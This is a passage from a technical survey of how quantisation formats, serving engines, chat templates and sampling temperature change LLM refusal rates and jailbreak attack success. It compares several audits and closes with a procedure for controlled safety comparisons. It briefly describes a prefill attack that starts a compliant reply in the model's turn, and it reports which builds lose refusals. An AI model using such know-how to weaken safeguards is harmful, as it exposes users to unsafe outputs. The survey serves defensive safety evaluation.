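### Quality scores, refusal wording and internal signals as substitutes for a safety test

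Kadadekar also examined whether quality scores could predict safety scores, by correlating the two across the available formats for each model. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. BERTScore, for instance, rose with refusal in three models and fell with it in the other three.

This result is weaker than it sounds. Each correlation comes from fewer than ten formats. If quality and safety were unrelated, and each model's correlation were equally likely to be positive or negative, all six would have the same sign only

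2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32

of the time, or about 3%. Mixed signs in nearly every pairing are therefore what noise would produce. Kadadekar acknowledges that the individual correlations have little statistical power and treats the hidden-danger rows as the decisive evidence. The practical advice doesn't depend on the reason for the mixed signs: a quality score that can't reliably predict refusal can't replace a refusal test.

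Kadadekar proposes a different shortcut, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI). Chat models tend to open their refusals with the same few words. In the audit, builds that refused less also opened their remaining refusals in more varied ways and made them longer. RTSI compares a build with its baseline on four features of its refusals:

- the share that begin with the most common opening
- the number of distinct openings divided by the number of refusals
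- the entropy of the openings, which is higher when refusals are spread evenly over many openings
- the average length in tokens

The score is a weighted sum,

RTSI = Σ wᵢ φᵢ

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the audit's rows, and wᵢ is proportional to the strength of that feature's correlation with refusal loss. For Llama-3.2-1B under GPTQ, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens. Its score is 0.43. Kadadekar treats scores below 0.10 as low risk and scores of 0.40 or more as high risk.

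Of the 45 non-baseline rows, 23 scored as low risk on RTSI, and all ten hidden-danger or near-hidden-danger rows were among the other 22. With only ten such rows, the 95% interval for the share that RTSI catches extends down to 72%. Kadadekar got the same result after leaving out each row in turn and recalculating the weights from the remaining 44. But this check doesn't test the choice of features or the 0.10 cutoff, which also came from these 45 rows. Kadadekar advises recalibrating RTSI before using it with other models or engines.

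A simpler rule that flags every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build, without reading any replies, would also catch all ten rows in the same data and would flag 23 rows instead of 22. The audit therefore gives little evidence that refusal wording adds information beyond the format name.

RTSI also needs refusals to analyse. Kadadekar tried it on published JailbreakBench replies from two models, one of which refused none of the 100 prompts. The formula gave that model a risk score of 0, the lowest possible. Kadadekar classed the result as insufficient data, and anyone who automates the screen would need the same exception. RTSI also saves little work, because the tester must still run the harmful prompts and identify the refusals.

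Signals inside the models were no better at picking out the dangerous builds. Kadadekar examined the six 16-bit models and the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds with four probes:

| Probe | Result |
|---|---|
| Change in the model's uncertainty about its first token | No difference between dangerous builds and the rest (p = 0.606) |
| Refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing | Nearly unchanged in every build (cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical) |
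| Change in how well the model's confidence is calibrated | Almost no correlation with RTSI |
| Rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts | 1.39 times the error in other neurons, but no higher in dangerous builds |

With only eleven quantised builds, the probes could have missed a moderate association. The neuron result suggests that rounding affects safety-related parts of a network more than other parts, but it doesn't explain why some builds kept more of their refusals than others.

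### Smaller and mixed effects in other audits

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested nine models from six families at 16 bits, as GPTQ INT8 builds and as AWQ INT4 builds, each at up to six sampling temperatures. A panel of six models judged about 2,000 replies from each of 161 configurations. In seven of the nine models, the AWQ INT4 build's ASR was no higher than the original's, but in SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model at 16 bits, ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

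Prasad and Pal suggest that 4-bit and 8-bit quantisation can be reasonable for strongly aligned models. That advice fits SmolLM3-3B, but Kadadekar's results contradict it. By keyword count, Llama-3.2-1B refused 93.6% of prompts at 16 bits, but when quantised it lost more refusals than any other model in that audit.

Prasad and Pal used GPTQ only at 8 bits and AWQ only at 4, so if a model's GPTQ build does better than its AWQ build, the cause could be either the method or the extra bits. Their results also don't cover 4-bit GPTQ, where Kadadekar's keyword-scored losses were largest. Comparing AWQ INT4 with the 16-bit original avoids the first problem, and on that comparison the two audits clearly differ. All five of Kadadekar's AWQ builds lost at least 14 points of refusal. However, the two audits' measures aren't identical, and a build can also have a lower ASR because it refuses more of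 everything.

Kharinaev and colleagues compared four quantisation methods (AWQ, QUIK, QUIP# and AQLM) at the same bit width on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. QUIK leaves a few important parts of each layer unquantised, while QUIP# and AQLM replace groups of weights with entries from a codebook. The main test set, OpenSafetyMini, contains 1,067 English prompts. To build it, they asked GPT-4o how likely a model would be to decline each candidate prompt, dropped those that scored low, and then removed poor ones by hand. The table gives the percentage of replies that Gemma 2 27B judged safe.

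| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, so an auditor who tested only one of the models would recommend a different method depending on which they chose. The results also depended on the prompts. On XSafety, the older set from which the team drew its prompts, the AWQ build of Llama scored only 0.6 points below the original model, compared with 3.6 points below on OpenSafetyMini. Kaya describes a version of the study covering 66 quantised variants, in which again no method was consistently the safest.

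Five linguists also labelled replies from some of the Llama builds, and the judge agreed with their labels 92% of the time. The linguists had a separate category for gibberish and repeated text, which helps to explain the 2-bit QUIP# result. That build's share of safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%, but only about half of the drop came from an increase in unsafe replies, and most of the rest was broken text. A judge that could choose only between refusal and compliance would have had to count the broken text as one or the other.

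*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models using the 8-bit mode and 4-bit NF4 format of bitsandbytes, a library that can quantise a model as it loads. The 8-bit, 4-bit and original 16-bit versions all ran in Transformers with each model's official chat template, so this comparison avoids the engine problem. The models received 100 plain harmful requests, and a keyword rule labelled their replies, which were at most 64 tokens long.

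For each build, the article reports the share of prompts whose label changed (the churn) and the share that went from refusal to compliance, which the team calls safety erosion. Subtracting safety erosion from churn gives the share that went from compliance to refusal. This assumes both are shares of all 100 prompts, as the whole-number percentages suggest.

| Model | Refusals lost, NF4 | Refusals gained, NF4 | Net change, NF4 | Net change, 8-bit |
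|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 5 | 16 | +11 | +8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 | −4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 4 | +2 | +3 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 | 9 | 0 | −4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that compression systematically weakens refusal, though they also tested pruning, which removes weights instead of rounding them. The net changes under 4-bit quantisation alone don't support that conclusion. Only Gemma-2-2B refused fewer requests, and Llama-3.2-1B refused 11 more. The 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-1B refused 8 more, which means much of the increase appeared with far less rounding.

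The keyword rule adds further doubt because it counts any reply with words like "illegal", "dangerous" or "harmful" as a refusal, even if the reply answers the request and only adds a warning.

The risk assessment in *Q-resafe* (2025) is broader. It varies the data used during quantisation, from ordinary task data to openly harmful examples, and treats quantisation without fine-tuning as a separate case. If a build has also been fine-tuned, its ASR reflects the new training as well as the rounding. One test generates 49 replies to each request under different sampling settings. If one harmful reply among the 49 counted as a success, that test's ASR wouldn't be comparable with one based on a single reply per request.

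An engine can quantise the KV cache, where it keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens, as well as the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts and found no bit width that was safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only about 3%. An audit of quantised weights therefore needs to run the quantised build and the original at the same cache precision.

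### The audits side by side

The table includes Kaya's results on jailbreak prompts for comparison. Only figures within a row are directly comparable, because the audits measure different outcomes.

| Audit | Models | 4-bit formats | Test size per build | Labels | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6, from 4 families | AWQ, GPTQ, Q4_K_M | Apparently 220 prompts | Keywords, plus model judges | Refusal down 12 to 68 points under AWQ and GPTQ; within 2.73 under Q4_K_M by the judge |
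| Prasad and Pal | 9, from 6 families | AWQ | About 2,000 replies at each temperature | Six model judges | ASR the same or lower in 7 of 9; up 17.5 points in SmolLM3-3B |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | 2, from 2 families | AWQ, QUIK, QUIP# | 1,067 prompts in the main set | Model judge, plus people for some builds | Safe replies between 8.6 points lower and 0.2 higher |
| Li and colleagues | 6, from 5 families | NF4 | 100 prompts | Keywords | Net change in refusals from −3 to +11 points |
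| Kaya | 3, from 2 families | mlx-lm default, plus AWQ, GPTQ and Q4_K_M for some models | 400 jailbreak prompts | Model judge | With the default format, compliance down 10.3 points in Llama-3.2-3B; no significant shift in the two Qwen models |

The choice of models doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because several models appear in more than one audit. Llama-3.2-1B's refusal rate fell 62 points under AWQ in Kadadekar's audit but rose 11 points under NF4 in Li and colleagues', although both used keyword rules. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell 14 points under AWQ and 19 under GPTQ in Kadadekar's audit, but had no net change in Li and colleagues'. For Mistral-7B, the refusal rate fell 16 points in Kadadekar's AWQ build, while the rate of safe replies fell 1.7 points in Kharinaev and colleagues' AWQ build of version 0.2.

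In each of these cases Kadadekar reports the larger loss. The AWQ and GPTQ formats can't fully explain the difference, because Prasad and Pal also tested AWQ, as did Kharinaev and colleagues. The audits also differ in their builds, engines, prompts and labels, and no two differ in just one of these.

### Llama-3.2-3B under AWQ

The disagreement is easiest to examine for Llama-3.2-3B, because both Kadadekar and Kaya tested it under AWQ at 4 bits. Kadadekar found that refusal fell by 22.7 points, while Kaya found no significant change in compliance.

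| | Kadadekar | Kaya |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Refusal down 22.7 points | Compliance up 1.0 point (95% interval −3.0 to +4.8) |
| Tool that made the build | AutoAWQ | mlx-lm |
| Engine for the AWQ build | Transformers | mlx-lm |
| Engine for the 16-bit baseline | Apparently Ollama | mlx-lm |
| Chat template | Not stated | The model's default |
| Prompts | Apparently 100 plain requests and 120 jailbreak prompts | 400 jailbreak prompts |
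| Labels | Keyword rule | Qwen2.5-14B, from the full reply |

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Kadadekar's figure is a net loss of 50 refusals out of 220 replies, and Kaya's interval excludes a rise in compliance of more than about 5 points. The two audits also disagree about GPTQ for this model. Refusal fell by 20.9 points in Kadadekar's, but compliance fell by 5.2 points in Kaya's. Both found that Q4_K_M changes little, and both seem to have run the Q4_K_M build in the same engine as its baseline.

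Differences between the builds are one possible explanation for the disagreement. Both are 4-bit AWQ builds of the same model, but they were made with different tools and may have used different calibration text. A model card for one of Kadadekar's AWQ builds, reproduced in FriendliAI's *Quantization Details*, lists 128 samples of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Kaya found that some builds shift a model's behaviour while others with the same number of bits per weight do not. If the build explains the disagreement, Kadadekar's build would still refuse less than the original when both run in the same engine.

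The **engine** and the chat template could also explain the disagreement. Kaya ran the AWQ build and the 16-bit model in the same engine with the same template, so neither the engine nor the template could have caused a difference between them. Kadadekar seems to have compared results from Ollama with results from Transformers. The agreement on Q4_K_M fits this explanation, but it fits the previous one equally well, because Q4_K_M also rounds the weights differently.

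The prompts differ in how far compliance can rise or fall. Kaya's 16-bit model complied with 45% of the jailbreak prompts, so a quantised build's compliance could be much higher or much lower. A model that already refuses nearly all plain harmful requests can lose many refusals but gain only a few. If Kadadekar's build lost refusals mainly on the plain requests, Kaya's prompts wouldn't have revealed it. Separate figures for the 100 AdvBench requests and the 120 jailbreak prompts would help show whether this happened.

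The **judge** may account for part of the gap. A keyword rule misses refusals in unfamiliar wording, and Kadadekar found that refusals became more varied in the builds that lost the most. For Llama-3.2-1B under AWQ, the judge's refusal rate was 31 points higher than the keyword rule's. A vague or incoherent reply without a refusal phrase also lowers Kadadekar's refusal rate, but Kaya's judge wouldn't count it as compliance. Gemma labelled replies from every row of Kadadekar's audit, so Gemma's figures for this build and the baseline would show how much of the 22.7-point fall comes from the keyword rule.

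## Separating the effects of family, format and serving engine

Take two invented model families, X and Y. A tester measures each at fp16 and as an AWQ build, with the same attack prompts, judge and serving engine, and gets these ASRs:

| | fp16 | AWQ | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Family X | 10% | 22% | +12 |
| Family Y | 14% | 15% | +1 |
| Y minus X | +4 | −7 | |

Someone who had results only for X at fp16 and Y under AWQ would conclude that Y is worse by 5 points. When both are tested in the same format, Y is worse by 4 points at fp16 but better by 7 under AWQ. The 5-point difference combines the 4-point gap between the families at fp16 with Y's 1-point rise under AWQ, and omits X's 12-point rise.

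Family and format interact when a format's effect differs in size or sign between families. The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(22 − 10) − (15 − 14) = 12 − 1 = 11 percentage points

With an interaction this large, the effect of AWQ has no single value. The average of 6.5 points describes neither family.

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it. If one family's ASR went from 2% to 4% and another's from 20% to 40%, both rates would have doubled, but the interaction would be 18 percentage points in absolute terms, so it helps to publish the starting rates along with the shifts. No change of scale could remove the interaction in the table, though, because X has the lower ASR at fp16 and Y has the lower ASR under AWQ.

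Kaya found an interaction between model and format on held-out jailbreak prompts. The default 4-bit format of mlx-lm lowered compliance by 10.3 points in Llama-3.2-3B and raised it by 3.8 points in Qwen3-4B, a difference of 14.1 points. The rise in Qwen3-4B wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but the 95% intervals for the two shifts (−14.0 to −6.2 and +0.2 to +7.5) don't overlap.

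### What a partial grid can reveal

Testers often run only some combinations of family, format and serving engine, because a build doesn't exist or a run costs too much. The table shows an example for families X and Y.

| Cells tested | Result | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| X at fp16, Y under AWQ | Y worse by 5 | Whether the gap comes from family or format |
| X and Y at fp16 | Y worse by 4 | Anything about the quantised builds |
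| X and Y under AWQ | Y better by 7 | Whether quantisation caused the gap |
| X at fp16 and under AWQ | AWQ adds 12 | Whether AWQ does the same to Y |
| All except Y under AWQ | Y worse by 4 at fp16; AWQ adds 12 to X | The interaction |
| All four | Interaction of 11 | |

The grid with three cells is the most likely to mislead, because it seems to give both effects. If the effects added up, Y under AWQ would have an ASR of 10 + 4 + 12 = 26%. The true figure is 15%, which can only be found by doing the fourth run.

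In a larger grid, any two families tested in the same two formats give one interaction, so a grid with some gaps can still be useful. Kadadekar's audit, for example, has no AWQ build of phi-2 but has a GPTQ build of every model. A study that tested family X at fp16 and under AWQ, and family Y at fp16 and under GPTQ, would give a shift for each family but no interaction, because any difference between the shifts could come from the family or the format.

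### Families without a 16-bit original

Some developers release a model only at low precision. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models with most of their weights in MXFP4. Such a family has no fp16 baseline, so the tester can't measure how much the developer's own quantisation changed refusal.

A 16-bit copy made from the released MXFP4 file can't show how the model behaved before rounding. MXFP4 values fit exactly into bf16, apart from those with extreme scales, so the copy contains the same rounded weights in a larger file. It can still help to test an engine that doesn't support MXFP4.

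One of the three comparisons that remain possible is to treat the release as the baseline and measure how further quantisation changes it, for example by making a Q4_K_M build. The weights in that build have been rounded twice, so the measured change isn't comparable with that of a Q4_K_M build made from a 16-bit original.

A tester can also compare the release with another family's build, running each as people would normally run it. This shows which of the two has the lower ASR, and someone choosing a model may need only that. It doesn't show whether the difference comes from safety training or precision.

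The other option is to convert the remaining families to MXFP4, so that at least the format matches. Kaya did this with 16-bit checkpoints, and compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 16.0 points in Llama-3.2-3B. But a developer who plans to release in MXFP4 can use quantisation-aware training, as Google DeepMind did for Gemma 4. Results from converted models may therefore be weak evidence about a family trained for the format.

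### How an engine effect can look like a format effect

Families X and Y ran in a single engine. Suppose instead that the fp16 models ran in Transformers and the AWQ builds in vLLM. To check for an engine effect, the tester also runs the fp16 models in vLLM:

| | fp16, Transformers | fp16, vLLM | AWQ, vLLM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Family X | 10% | 17% | 22% |
| Family Y | 14% | 14% | 15% |

Changing the engine accounts for 7 of X's 12 points, and AWQ for the other 5. Within vLLM, the interaction between family and format is only 4 points (5 − 1). The remaining 7 points are an interaction between family and engine. Without the middle column, the tester would have attributed them to AWQ.

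Two engines can give different outputs from identical weights because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down. Adding the small numbers first gives 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. Engines split up and order these sums differently. The resulting tiny differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks.

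### A noise floor for quantisation comparisons

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) make the most direct comparison of such differences with quantisation in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*. They tested two decision models from Cloudflare, Clef-flash with 9 billion parameters and Clef with 27 billion. Decision models choose one option from a fixed list, such as the intent behind a customer's message. They took the first 200 questions from each of twelve public tasks, 2,400 in all, and counted how many decisions changed when they varied one thing at a time.

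Besides varying the weights, they restarted the server with identical settings, switched engines, and changed the batch size (the number of requests processed together) and the kernel (the low-level routine that does a layer's arithmetic). The Transformers version they used selected a kernel based on which software packages were installed, without reporting which one. They compared each quantised build with a 16-bit model in the same engine.

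| What changed | Clef-flash, decisions changed | Clef, decisions changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Restart, llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart, vLLM, FP8 | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart, vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Engine, Transformers to llama.cpp | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| Engine, Transformers to vLLM | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
| Batch size, 1 to 8 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
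| Kernel | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| 16-bit to Q8_0 | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| 16-bit to FP8 | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| 16-bit to Q4_K_M | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| 16-bit to NVFP4 | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

Restarts and changes of engine, batch or kernel altered between 0 and 0.92% of decisions, while 4-bit builds altered 3.5% to 5.8%. Every 4-bit effect was clearly larger than the effect of every other source of variation on the same model. The 8-bit effects were clearly larger in 29 of 32 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involved Q8_0.

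Blagojevich and Sunderland registered five predictions before analysing the quantised builds, and two failed. These were that FP8 would change no more decisions than restarting the 16-bit model, and that changing the engine would matter at least as much as 8-bit quantisation. An 8-bit build therefore does not behave quite like the 16-bit model. Q8_0 comes closer than FP8, perhaps because these FP8 builds also rounded the activations.

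The restart figures depend on which server instances the tester compares. Clef's NVFP4 build differed by 22 decisions between the first instance and each of the other two, but by only 4 between the second and third. Its difference from the 16-bit reference was steadier, at 137, 139 and 137 decisions. Restarting changed which borderline decisions flipped but hardly changed how many did. The vLLM servers also handled up to 16 requests at once, so the restart figures include some differences in batching.

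The effects of format and engine were not additive. Clef's FP8 build differed from the 16-bit model in vLLM on 39 decisions, but from the 16-bit model in Transformers on only 33, because on some questions the change of engine cancelled the effect of the change of format. A comparison across engines can therefore understate a format's effect as well as overstate it.

Most of the changes did not show up in accuracy. Clef's Q4_K_M build answered 1,000 of the 31,275 questions differently. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right and 134 from one wrong answer to another, for a net loss of six correct answers. A refusal rate can hide changes in individual responses in the same way.

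These percentages do not carry over directly to refusal. Clef chooses an option in a single pass without writing text, whereas a chat model writes its refusal token by token, and one different token near the start can lead to a different reply. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the judged label for 3% to 10% of prompts when the reply was prefilled with the first words of a compliant answer. The two Clef models also share a design and ran on one type of machine, an NVIDIA GB10, so other families and hardware may have higher or lower noise floors.

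### Larger engine effects in generated text

Engine effects can be far larger when a model writes its answer. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models at 16 bits in Transformers and five other engines. They used greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable token), processed one request at a time and applied the chat template themselves. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 16.6 points lower in Ollama (61.9%) than in Transformers (78.5%). Qwen3 4B's GSM8K scores varied by less than half a point between engines.

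Much of the gap came from Ollama's default settings. Ollama added an extra beginning-of-text token to prompts that already had their template. Removing the token raised the GSM8K score by 7.4 points for the DeepSeek model and 8.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but made no difference for Qwen3 4B, whose template doesn't use such a token. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared. Turning the penalty off raised the DeepSeek model's score by 11.7 points and Llama's by 1.7.

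These defaults help to explain why the engine had little effect for Clef but a large one here. Once prompts and settings match, the remaining differences are mostly numerical, though they can still be noticeable on a small test. In Ollama, turning off prefix caching, which reuses earlier work when prompts start the same way, changed the DeepSeek model's score on a 198-question science test by seven questions, or 3.5 percentage points.

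Pape and colleagues also ran JailbreakBench. When only the engine changed, the DeepSeek model's ASR varied by 8.9 points, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed robust with every engine. This matches the invented example of X and Y, in which the engine affects one family's result but not the other's. But the two models' ASRs in vLLM were very different, at 51.8% and 2.0%, so the DeepSeek model had many more borderline replies that a small numerical change could flip. The search for causes covered only the mathematics and science tests, and it remains unclear how much of the 8.9 points comes from defaults that a tester could correct.

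This result matters for Kadadekar's audit, which appears to have compared baselines in Ollama with AWQ and GPTQ builds in Transformers. An engine effect of 9 points could account for much of Mistral-7B's 12- and 16-point drops in refusal rate. It would not explain most of Llama-3.2-1B's much larger drops, though a difference in chat templates might. Pape and colleagues ruled out such a difference in their own design.

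Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) also found that engine effects varied by family. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect*, they ran each of three small models at 16 bits in several frameworks. The six benchmarks tested factual knowledge and social bias, not refusal. The table gives the average difference in score from plain Transformers under greedy decoding, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1. LangChain is software that prepares prompts and passes them to Transformers.

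| Model | LangChain | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.055 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.011 |

Tests of only Llama and Gemma would make vLLM and Transformers seem interchangeable, but Qwen's results differed between the two. Masoudian and colleagues attribute this difference to vLLM's kernels, but their list of default settings suggests another explanation. Qwen's default repetition penalty was 1.1 in Transformers and 1.0 in vLLM, while Llama's and Gemma's was 1.0 in both. The settings they fixed for greedy decoding don't include this penalty, which can change the output even without random sampling. When they later set it to 1.1 everywhere, Qwen's average difference on the factual benchmarks fell from 0.017 to 0.007, although the replies now included sampling noise.

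Left at their defaults, the engines run quite different tests. These are the defaults that Masoudian and colleagues list for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Setting | Transformers | vLLM | Ollama |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Temperature | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Top-p (keep the likeliest tokens up to this total probability) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Top-k (keep this many tokens) | 50 | off | 40 |
| Repetition penalty | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
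| Longest reply, in tokens | 20 | 16 | no limit |

A reply that stops after 16 tokens may begin an answer without reaching its harmful content, or end before a refusal becomes clear. The judge would then compare fragments from vLLM with full replies from Ollama.

Masoudian and colleagues estimate that the engine itself accounts for about 39% of the variance between frameworks at default settings (0.00074 of 0.00190), and that sampling and other defaults account for the rest. If the repetition penalty did differ during greedy decoding, part of that 39% also comes from defaults.

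Readers of published results often can't check any of this. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran open-weight models locally. Of the 2,257 that shared no code, only 36% named the serving engine they used.

### Chat templates

The LangChain column comes closest to testing prompt handling alone. LangChain used the same copy of the model as plain Transformers and changed only how the prompt reached it, yet Llama's scores moved by 0.049 on average, almost as much as in Ollama. The prompt-handling mistake would look like a family effect to anyone who didn't know that the prompts differed.

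Safety training uses prompts in the developer's own template, so refusal may weaken when the template's markers are missing or misplaced. A GGUF file can carry its own template, so the tester has to check that it matches the original model's. Applying the right template isn't always enough, since Ollama added an extra token after Pape and colleagues had formatted the prompt.

Some templates, such as Llama's, also include a date, so two runs a week apart can receive slightly different prompts. Kaya fixed the date, converted each prompt to token IDs once, and sent the same IDs to llama.cpp and mlx-lm. This removes differences in templates and tokenizers.

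Template errors are different from attacks that deliberately use the template. Kaya cites a 2026 study by Park and colleagues, who tested GGUF builds by placing the beginning of a compliant reply in the model's own turn. At 2 bits, the failures were concentrated in the smallest models. To measure that attack, a tester needs a correct template in both builds, or the result will combine the attack with a formatting fault.

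### Temperature and label flips

Even with the same engine, template and weights, a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. At each step the model gives every token a score z, and the probability of choosing token i is

exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures give less likely tokens more of a chance.

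The temperature also affects how a shift in the weights shows up, and a test with greedy decoding can exaggerate one change and miss another. Suppose a reply can begin with either a refusing token or a complying one, and the refusing token's logit is 0.2 higher. If quantisation makes the complying token's logit 0.2 higher instead, the model switches from always refusing to always complying under greedy decoding, but at T = 1 the chance of complying rises only from 45% to 55%. If quantisation instead reduces the refusing token's lead from 2 to 1, the greedy reply is still a refusal, but at T = 1 the chance of complying rises from 12% to 27%.

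Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often labels change when a request is repeated. He sent 876 plain harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku label each reply as refusing, partly complying or complying. The table gives the share of requests whose five labels weren't all the same.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
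|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Gemma and Llama flip about equally often with greedy decoding, but at T = 1 Llama flips almost twice as often as Gemma. A comparison of two families at one temperature may therefore not hold at another.

Greedy decoding should in principle give the same reply every time, so the flips at T = 0 come from numerical differences or from the judge. Larsen traced at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 greedy flips to the judge alone. Kaya regenerated 100 greedy replies from each of two models with mlx-lm and got identical text, so the amount of noise at T = 0 depends on the setup.

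These flip rates aren't directly comparable with churn between two builds, because five replies are more likely to include a difference than two. If a model complies with a request 10% of the time, two replies differ 18% of the time, while a set of five includes both outcomes 41% of the time.

Prasad and Pal found a flip rate as high as 53.0% at T = 1 among their more vulnerable models, even where the average ASR had changed only modestly. They also examined whether quantisation and temperature amplify each other's effects. In most cases the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Their index of extra damage, which is positive when the two amplify each other, ranged from −0.195 to +0.045. That is reassuring about the average across their models, but a build still needs testing at the temperature people will use.

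The effect of temperature can also depend on model family. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on harmless data and tested them on 440 unsafe requests. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average share of requests that the Llama-based models fulfilled, but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones. At 0.7, repeated tests of the same model also differed enough to affect a researcher's conclusion.

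Taking several replies per prompt reduces this noise. If prompt i draws a harmful reply with probability pᵢ, then with n prompts and K independent replies to each, the standard error that sampling adds to the average ASR is

√( Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / K ) / n

Suppose an attack is equally likely to succeed or fail on 40 of 200 prompts, and its outcome on each of the others never varies. If the ASR is the share of replies, not prompts, in which the attack succeeds, its standard error is 1.6 percentage points with one reply per prompt and 0.7 with five. Extra replies can't correct for a small or unrepresentative set of prompts.

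Larsen estimates that one reply per request is enough with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1. His requests contained no jailbreaks. Within each model, requests that drew more compliance were less stable, so jailbreak prompts may need more replies than he estimates.

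### A procedure for controlled comparisons

1. **Run the 16-bit original in every engine that will run a quantised build.** For a GGUF build, convert the same 16-bit checkpoint to a 16-bit GGUF file and run it in llama.cpp. For AWQ in vLLM, run the original in vLLM. Calculate each format's shift within its own engine, and use the 16-bit runs to measure the difference between engines.

2. **Pin the template.** Format each prompt once with the developer's template and a fixed date, save the token numbers, and send the same numbers to every engine that accepts them. Check what actually reaches the model, including any token the engine adds at the start. Each family keeps its own template, but the wording of the system prompt should match unless the system prompt is what the test compares.

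3. **Set every generation option explicitly.** These include temperature, top-p, top-k, repetition penalty and maximum length. Use the same batch size and cache precision for all builds, turn prefix caching off or keep it the same, and record the engine's version and the kernel that ran.

4. **Repeat the baseline after restarting the server.** Repeat the quantised build too, because Clef's NVFP4 build had a higher noise floor in vLLM than its 16-bit original. Blagojevich and Sunderland advise more than one repeat, and reporting the largest difference between any two.

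5. **Add an 8-bit build in the same engine as a null.** The repeated baseline measures noise with no change to the weights, and the 8-bit build measures what a very small change does. A 4-bit shift no larger than these is weak evidence of a format effect. If the 8-bit build shifts nearly as far as the 4-bit one, check the template and settings before blaming the rounding.

6. **Take several replies per prompt at the temperature people will use.** Five is a reasonable start for a pilot, which will show whether the labels vary enough to need more. A greedy run is a useful addition because it removes most of the sampling noise, but it doesn't replace the sampled one.

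Testing two families with one 4-bit format in a single engine takes ten runs. For each family, the tester runs the 16-bit original twice, the 8-bit build once and the 4-bit build twice. With 400 prompts and five replies to each prompt per run, the tester has 20,000 replies to label. To save time, the repeats can use a fixed subset of the prompts, as long as the tester compares them with the first run on the same subset.

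## Choosing the model families

Testing a family in one 4-bit format takes five runs, so most testers can test only a few families. The families they choose determine the baseline rates and limit how far the results apply to untested models.

### How far families differ before quantisation

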